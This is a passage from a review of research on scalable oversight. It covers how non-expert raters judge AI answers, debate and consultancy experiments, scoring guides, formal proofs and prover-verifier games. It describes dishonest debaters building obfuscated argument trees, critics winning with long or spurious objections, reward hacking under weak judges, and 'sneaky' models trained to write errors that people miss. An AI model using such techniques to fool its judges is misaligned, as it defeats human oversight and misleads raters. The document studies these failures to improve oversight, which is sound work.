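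A person working with a model could score higher than either would alone without judging any arguments, by answering the questions she knows and copying the model on the rest. Suppose she knows 40% of the answers and would score 55% alone by guessing the rest from four options. The model scores 70%, and is just as likely to be right on the questions she knows as on the others. With the model's help, she will score 82%. But if the model already knows everything she knows, she will score 70%, the same as the model. As models learn more of what people know, the gain over the model alone should shrink.

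The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably ask more about hard questions, so long conversations may reflect difficulty rather than failed questioning. On the reading questions, the number of messages made no difference, so the gains there must have another explanation. But the idea does explain why Recchia's own participants did worse than the model. They began at 55% on two-option questions, so they knew few answers they could have contributed.

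### Researching an answer online

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, more money and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 each. The questions were split evenly among contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers reworded existing questions or wrote new ones so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the text.

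Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer with reasoning from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and gave a second estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a third estimate. As before, the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it was right more often than not.

Some questions were well suited to research. In one, participants chose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by one word. A participant who looked up both words found a dictionary entry that translated one as yelling or howling.

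After their research, participants were right 74% of the time, about the same as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Half of them had also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer, and that half was right 73% of the time. Specialists reviewed these suggested lines of research for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought only about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

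Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of this group's scores was 12 percentage points, compared with about 5 in the main experiment. People who saw GPT-4's answers scored close to GPT-4 itself, as one would expect if most of them largely relied on it. Seeing the answers may have held the best researchers back. Ten people are too few to show this, but it is worth testing.

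Research turned up the answer much more often here than on GPQA. If people either find the answer or guess, a score of 73% with two options means the ten people found about 46% of the answers, compared with about 12% for the outsiders on GPQA. GPQA's questions were designed to be harder to research, so how much a search engine helps a rater depends heavily on the question.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims.

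Even a fair-minded researcher could make this mistake. A wrong answer from a capable system usually contains many true statements, as the argument for the heart drugs did. It can contain as many as a right answer, so confirming them should change a reader's confidence very little.

Another possible explanation is that the web is misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case people who had never seen its answer would also have drifted toward the wrong one. Some participants also had instructions to use any spare time to verify specific claims in the AI's answer, which may have encouraged them to collect confirmations. But confidence in wrong answers also rose among the participants with the $15 bonus, who had no such instruction.

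Raters who don't see the AI's answer may have a similar bias. Recchia and colleagues warn that a rater judging a system with a good reputation may already know or guess its answer, and lean towards that answer before seeing any evidence.

A reader's research can also expose a false claim she would otherwise have no reason to doubt, but only if she checks the right thing. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about things that don't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025, listed its outcomes, and cited credible sources on topics it might have covered. Mistral's Le Chat answered that UNESCO had adopted a charter on AI education in May 2025. A reader who had never heard of the summit would have found no conflict with her beliefs, and the sources would have reassured her unless she opened them and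 noticed that none mentioned it.

In the same study, three academics rated the chatbots' answers in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the academics relied more on surface features such as fluency and structure, and let some well-written errors pass. With only three evaluators, the study can illustrate this problem but not measure how common it is.

### Whether seeing the reasoning helps

A rater usually sees the reasons for an AI's answer as well as the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether the reasons help people spot errors in mathematics. They recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading, and used 40 problems at about the level of American school competitions. Each student judged whether a language model's answers were right, seeing only the answer on eight problems and both the answer and the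 model's reasoning on eight.

The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. Each figure is based on about 150 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the reasoning might even have helped a little. The students could probably have worked out most of it themselves.

The reasoning did help weaker judges. When three AI models had to judge the answers without first working through the problems, they were right 55% of the time when they saw only the answer and 85% when they also saw the reasoning. Explanations may help novices less in other fields, because mathematics is a favourable case. An explanation of a medical answer, for example, usually contains more claims that a novice has to take on trust. Zhu and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations can make people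 more confident in wrong answers even when the explanations add no information.

The researchers then used AI judges to measure what they call error verifiability, or how well a model's reasoning helps a judge tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups according to whether the answer was right, and whether a judge would have assessed it correctly without seeing the reasoning. The score is the average of the judges' accuracy in the four groups. A judge who accepted every answer would get 0.5, no matter how often the model was right.

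Across seven models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because the judges were worse at recognising their wrong answers. Training on people's preferences seemed to have a similar effect. For a small model called Tulu 3.1, the researchers looked at wrong answers to primary-school maths problems that a judge would have accepted without the reasoning. Seeing the model's reasoning led the judges to reject 72% of these answers before the training, but only 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all of a model's reasoning more fluent, and so removes signs that would have revealed an error.

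At least part of the pattern across models may have a simpler cause. A better model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so the ones it still makes are likely to be harder for any judge to spot. Sorting the answers into four groups corrects for this only partly. Whatever the cause, the remaining errors are harder to find, and a rater who gets used to being right about a better model's answers has less reason to look for them.

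Rewording the reasoning or adding statements of the model's confidence didn't help the judges. They did better when the researchers added information from elsewhere. For mathematics, the researchers had the model compare several of its own solutions and point out inconsistencies, and for factual questions they used outside fact-checking. This agrees with the human experiments, in which people's accuracy depended on whether they had, or could find, the facts that distinguished the two answers.

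### Where lay raters do as well as experts

Lay raters can judge some qualities of an answer without help. If an answer is meant for people who don't know the subject, they are the best judges of whether they can follow it. An expert may not notice a missing step because she fills it in herself. Xu's experts and crowd workers gave equal weight to how easy an answer was to follow. Lay raters should also be able to tell whether an answer is polite and whether it addresses their question.

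Non-experts can also judge accuracy when they have the evidence and the time and skill to use it. The freelance writers who found 90% of the planted errors could check the summaries against the stories, and the undergraduates could do the mathematics themselves, so whether they counted as experts made little difference. Non-experts can also judge answers to specialist questions if a reliable source settles them in plain terms, as a dictionary might for a Lojban translation.

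Knowing the field doesn't guarantee good judgment. The students in Wen's experiment misjudged nearly a third of the programs even before the model was trained to win approval, and the experts in *Style Over Substance* strongly favoured longer answers. Recchia's figures suggest that some careful non-experts can far outperform most other non-experts when they research a question themselves, so developers could gain a good deal by choosing and paying raters well, even without hiring specialists.

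Xu and colleagues recommend that developers collect separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding instead of a single overall preference. A developer could then have lay raters judge clarity and have experts, or people with good sources and enough time, judge accuracy. With only overall preferences, the reward model is trained the same way whether a lay rater chose an answer because it was true or because it was easy to read.

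## Ways to make up for the rater's missing knowledge

A developer can hire specialists to judge accuracy, but some questions have no specialists, and specialists have limited time. For the remaining questions, she can keep her current raters and change what they see. In most of the research on this approach, the rater sees a second AI system argue against the first.

### How a rival could help

Novices often miss a flaw because the objection never occurs to them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which an opposing AI system raises the objection. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers would train both systems on the judge's decisions, much as they now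 train systems on raters' choices.

In one of their examples, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh both points even if she had forgotten about passports and never heard of the expedited service. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind.

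Such a rival could have helped the pharmacist who believed the story about cathedral windows. It might have told her that some old panes are thicker at the top or along one side, which she would not have thought to ask about but could check by looking. If the panes had sagged, they would all be thickest at the bottom. But a rival can also raise objections that a novice can't assess. A patient who heard two cardiologists argue about encainide in 1985 would have known what they disagreed about, but not who was right.

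Irving and colleagues hope that debates will end at a statement the judge can check. They compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't judge a single move by a program far stronger than she is, but if two copies of the program play the game to the end, she can count the score.

They also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the judge is a computer program whose running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that it can solve in that time. If one system offers an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. If two perfect players debate, it can handle every question that a computer could solve with memory limited in the same way, however long the computation took.

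Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can check a claim without doing all the work herself. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She then has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her two numbers add up to 78,499, at least one is wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice has to split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime. She has done 20 additions and one test, whereas counting the primes herself could have taken a million tests.

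The judge must also be able to trust what the debaters show her. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that tried to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels, which they could not alter.

They say the whole proposal rests on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. The primes example suggests one way it could fail, since Bob has to know at every step which half of the range is wrong. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

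### Arguments too intricate to fault

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials with people as debaters and judges. Debaters on the wrong side found several ways to mislead the judge, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. One was to say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. If the debaters were AI systems, the organisers could save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent ask the copy what it meant.

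The researchers had no remedy for long arguments with a flaw that neither side can find. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that computers can show is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X, and therefore none at all. His opponent knows that one of these statements must be false, but she can't tell which without finding out where a factor lies. He can also say that her proof that the number is not prime must contain a mistake, though he can't say where.

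Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this particular trick, because it is much easier to prove that a number isn't prime than to find its factors. But they could build similar arguments, without any such clue, for every physics question they studied. To build one, the debater starts with the answer he has to defend and picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He then defends that claim in the same way, and so on, until he has a large tree of claims that are nearly all true.

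Suppose the tree has 200 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check ten chosen at random. She will find the wrong one 5% of the time. If all ten hold up, the odds that the argument is sound should rise by a factor of only about 1.05, because a flawed argument like this one passes the check 95% of the time, almost as often as an honest argument in which every step is right.

The problem also affects honest experts. Barnes and Christiano write that an expert can be justified in being 90% confident of an answer much more often than she can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson can check step by step. Her concepts let her reason compactly, and she may trust them from long experience rather than because she can derive them from anything simpler. Without them, her argument becomes so long that she might miss a mistake in it herself.

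Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offered a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which they revised in July 2026. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, as before, but Bob now only estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither of them can say where the flaw is, Alice can't show that any of Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and she loses. The researchers proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without doing much more computation than she does.

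But Alice can also lose when she is right. She can count on winning only if she has a stable argument, meaning one in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect whether the main claim is true. Suppose her argument needs 100 independent claims to be true, and Bob gives each a 99% chance. The chance that they are all true is then only 37%. If her conclusion needed just 70 of the 100, Bob's doubts would hardly matter. An argument that needs all 100 loses even when it is correct, because the procedure can't distinguish it from a false one.

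The researchers found that their definition of stability had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and they corrected the theorem. The corrected theorem still assumes that the judge can correctly assess the small claims at the end, so the judge still needs domain knowledge if even the smallest claims require training to assess, as they might in cardiology.

### Debates about a story the judge hadn't read

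The first encouraging experiments with people gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, mostly members of a university debating team, argued about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. The debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked real quotations so that the judge could trust them.

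The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for a randomly chosen answer and the judge could ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In consultancies, 52% of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant kept the relevant evidence from them. In debates, 46% happened because the honest debater missed an argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with both procedures.

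*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI systems | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing, but less accurate when they did the same for consultants. This is good evidence that persuasiveness can help judges find the truth when the person arguing has an opponent, at least when a quotation can settle the question.

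Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when no text is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, and AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but judges did clearly better with a debate than alone only when the debaters had an article the judges couldn't see. In those cases, giving the judges the article worked better than debate or consultancy. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all.

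The "novices" in these experiments were competent readers who didn't have the book. They knew how stories work, so they could tell what a quotation implied as soon as they saw it. Somebody who doesn't know cardiology may read a genuine passage about heart rhythms and still not know what follows from it. The experiments therefore show that debate can supply missing facts to a judge who already knows how to draw conclusions from them. A rater outside her field would need help drawing the conclusions too.

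Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its answer, which is closer to how people use AI systems. The judges were about as easily convinced whether its answer was right or wrong. They accepted wrong answers much less often when an opponent argued against the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

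### Judges who know little or believe something false

The most recent evidence on how people judge subjects they don't know comes from Carro and colleagues, in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. For example, someone who thinks no supersonic airliner ever flew will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. The researchers had about half the participants start with a false belief of this sort. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three turns each, and neither had a document that the participants lacked.

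The study had 507 participants in five conditions. When participants read a debate and then judged the same question again, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

I can't attribute the whole 16-point gain to learning, since a group that starts below 50% can gain just by becoming unsure.

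If the debate had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. Judges in the debate group gave 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. Across the four conditions with a debate, judges ended up right between 54% and 63% of the time. If raters preferred the true answer 60% of the time, a reward model should score it about 0.4 higher than the false one, which is a modest advantage.

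Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate small groups of judges would have been if they had voted. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 45.8% and 65.3% when confident judges' votes counted for more. Most of this gain came from the debate, since 61% of individual judgments were correct after it and voting added only one to four points. Before the debate, when individuals were right slightly less than half the time, voting lowered accuracy, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate made no difference.

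For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each judged several claims, such as that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claims using scientific sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy.

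In consultancy, where a judge hears only one side, the truth can have a weak advantage. Consultants arguing for the right answer changed the minds of 75% of judges who started out wrong, while those arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of 51% of judges who started out right. Debate protected people who started out right better than consultancy did. Among those who accepted the consensus, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

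Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62% to 69% when they read debates, about as much as the others' did. It also rose with consultancy, and the difference between the two procedures was not statistically significant for sceptics. Their general scepticism had hardly affected their initial accuracy on these claims, so the experiment is a weak test of whether debate can correct a false belief that someone relies on.

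### Using debates to train AI systems

Developers already use AI judges in place of many human raters, and a weak AI judge faces much the same problem as a novice. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate for such judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority, the opposite of "truth wins". In panels of different models, judges in an incorrect minority gave up their answer more often.

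*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate helps. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge, which could see everything the others saw, decided whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions.

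In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. The researchers say that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. But a novice would find it hard to treat objections as claims to check, because she may have no way to check them. A single critique worked as well as several rounds of argument. Elasky and colleagues also cite studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

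Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, then trained a model this way. It solved competition-style mathematics problems and played the critic, while a weaker model judged. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising during training, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, much as in Wang's experiments. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between that figure and the 72.6% peak.

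This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers think an AI system trained in debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules prevent it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

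Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the incentive to win. Two AI systems that disagreed on an expert-level question looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak AI judges then chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The researchers assume that the systems are honest. They also show that when the two systems usually reach agreement, the result depends mainly on them rather than on the judge. The judge is then mostly trusting the systems, which is reasonable if they are trustworthy but doesn't protect against a mistake they share.

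### Sending questions to people who know

A developer can also leave the answers as they are and choose raters who know the subject. In the simple model, where one rater in five knows the subject and the rest choose the true answer 30% of the time, raters prefer the false answer overall. If experts took over about one in seven of the uninformed ratings, raters would choose the two answers equally often. For raters to prefer the true answer 80% of the time, experts would have to take over about seven in ten of the uninformed ratings.

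Somebody first has to recognise which questions need an expert, and what kind of expert they need. A question's topic is an unreliable guide to this. Sorting by topic would have sent Roy Meadow's testimony about cot deaths to another paediatrician, but a statistician would have caught the mistake.

Expert time is also expensive. Xu's experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair of answers, and at that rate a hundred thousand comparisons would take 25,000 to 50,000 hours. Elasky and colleagues add that developers usually collect expert ratings before training starts. As the system changes, more of the ratings apply to answers it no longer gives, and the experts may never have seen its new, polished errors.

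Experts in the same field also disagree. Xu and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.40 among economists. If the economists chose the first and second answers about equally often, two of them would choose the same answer 70% of the time. If every disagreement came from a mistake, each economist would be right about 82% of the time. Some of the disagreements were probably about what makes a good answer, and a majority vote would then hide a difference that developers might want to know about.

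On some questions, no expert can yet judge the answer. If a developer in 1985 had asked cardiologists to rate an answer recommending encainide, many would have approved it, and training on their ratings would have favoured the recommendation. Experts may also know less than the system, as they now seem to on GPQA's science questions. When an expert and the system disagree on such questions, the expert will usually be wrong.

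### Scoring guides

An expert can help other people, or an AI system, judge answers by listing what a good answer should contain. The crowd workers in Xu's study couldn't have noticed that an explanation of baldness left out genetics, but anyone can check whether it mentions genetics if told to. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical answers, OpenAI had 262 doctors write 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation. A language model then decides which criteria an answer meets.

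A guide helps most when raters need little knowledge to apply its criteria. "Mentions the risk of bleeding" is easy to check, but "explains the risk of bleeding correctly" requires much of the knowledge that the guide was supposed to replace. The expert who writes the guide also has to anticipate mistakes. An answer can satisfy every item and add a dangerous falsehood that the list doesn't cover, and training will reward it if raters look only at the list. The guide can also repeat the expert's own errors. In 1985, a cardiologist's guide might well have given points for recommending a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, because a trial had not yet found that some of these drugs increased deaths among heart attack patients.

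### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do nearly all of the checking. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The reader doesn't have to follow the steps or trust whoever wrote them. The program also detects a single flaw hidden in a long argument.

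In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public, many of them with formal proofs in Lean. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take one person about 14 years. OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors, so specialists still need to check those.

A formal proof establishes only the formal statement, and the reader still has to know that this statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, mathematicians believe but have not proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes this formally as "for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most two". Lean would accept a short proof, because the statement allows p and q to be the same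 prime. The proof would be correct but would only show that there are infinitely many primes, a result known since Euclid.

A careful layperson might catch that mistake, but noticing other mismatches requires knowledge of the field and of the software. Lean's main mathematics library, for instance, defines the derivative of a function as zero at any point where the derivative doesn't exist. The convention is harmless for people who know about it, but a reader who doesn't might take a statement that some derivative is zero to mean that a curve is flat at that point, when it could have a sharp corner there. In advanced mathematics, a single statement can depend on dozens of definitions, and few people know them all well enough to notice that one is slightly off.

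Still, reading a statement and its definitions takes much less time than checking a proof of a hundred pages, and a few specialists could do it for everyone. The method also works for software, though the requirements can likewise leave something out. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output be in alphabetical order, unless the requirement also says the output must contain every item in the input.

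Proofs help much less outside mathematics and software. Someone could have written the argument for encainide in Lean, but "removing the irregular beats removes the danger" would have had to be an assumption. Lean would have confirmed that the conclusion followed from that assumption without testing whether it was true, so the proof would not have prevented the patients' deaths.

### Training systems to write answers that are easier to check

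Answers in other fields can also require less knowledge from the reader. The simplest example is the quotation tool in the debates about stories, which confirmed that a passage came from the text. Such a tool would have helped readers who asked a chatbot about an invented summit and got real sources that never mentioned it. But a genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out what matters, and in the consultancies, judges' mistakes most often happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence.

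Developers can also reward a system for being easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier model to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They then rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In some rounds they instead told the larger model to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. They used these incorrect solutions to train the verifier further.

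As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, which suggests that writing for a weak AI judge can also make answers clearer to people. But they became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, because the same procedure taught the model to write errors that people were less likely to notice. Making the larger model's answers easier to check also reduced their accuracy somewhat.

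The method needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions were correct. Developers would have to hope that the habit of writing checkable answers carries over to questions nobody can grade. Elasky and colleagues note that this kind of training aims at clear reasoning more than at true conclusions. The people in the experiment were checking school mathematics and already knew the rules that linked each step to the next, so they needed only a clearer explanation.
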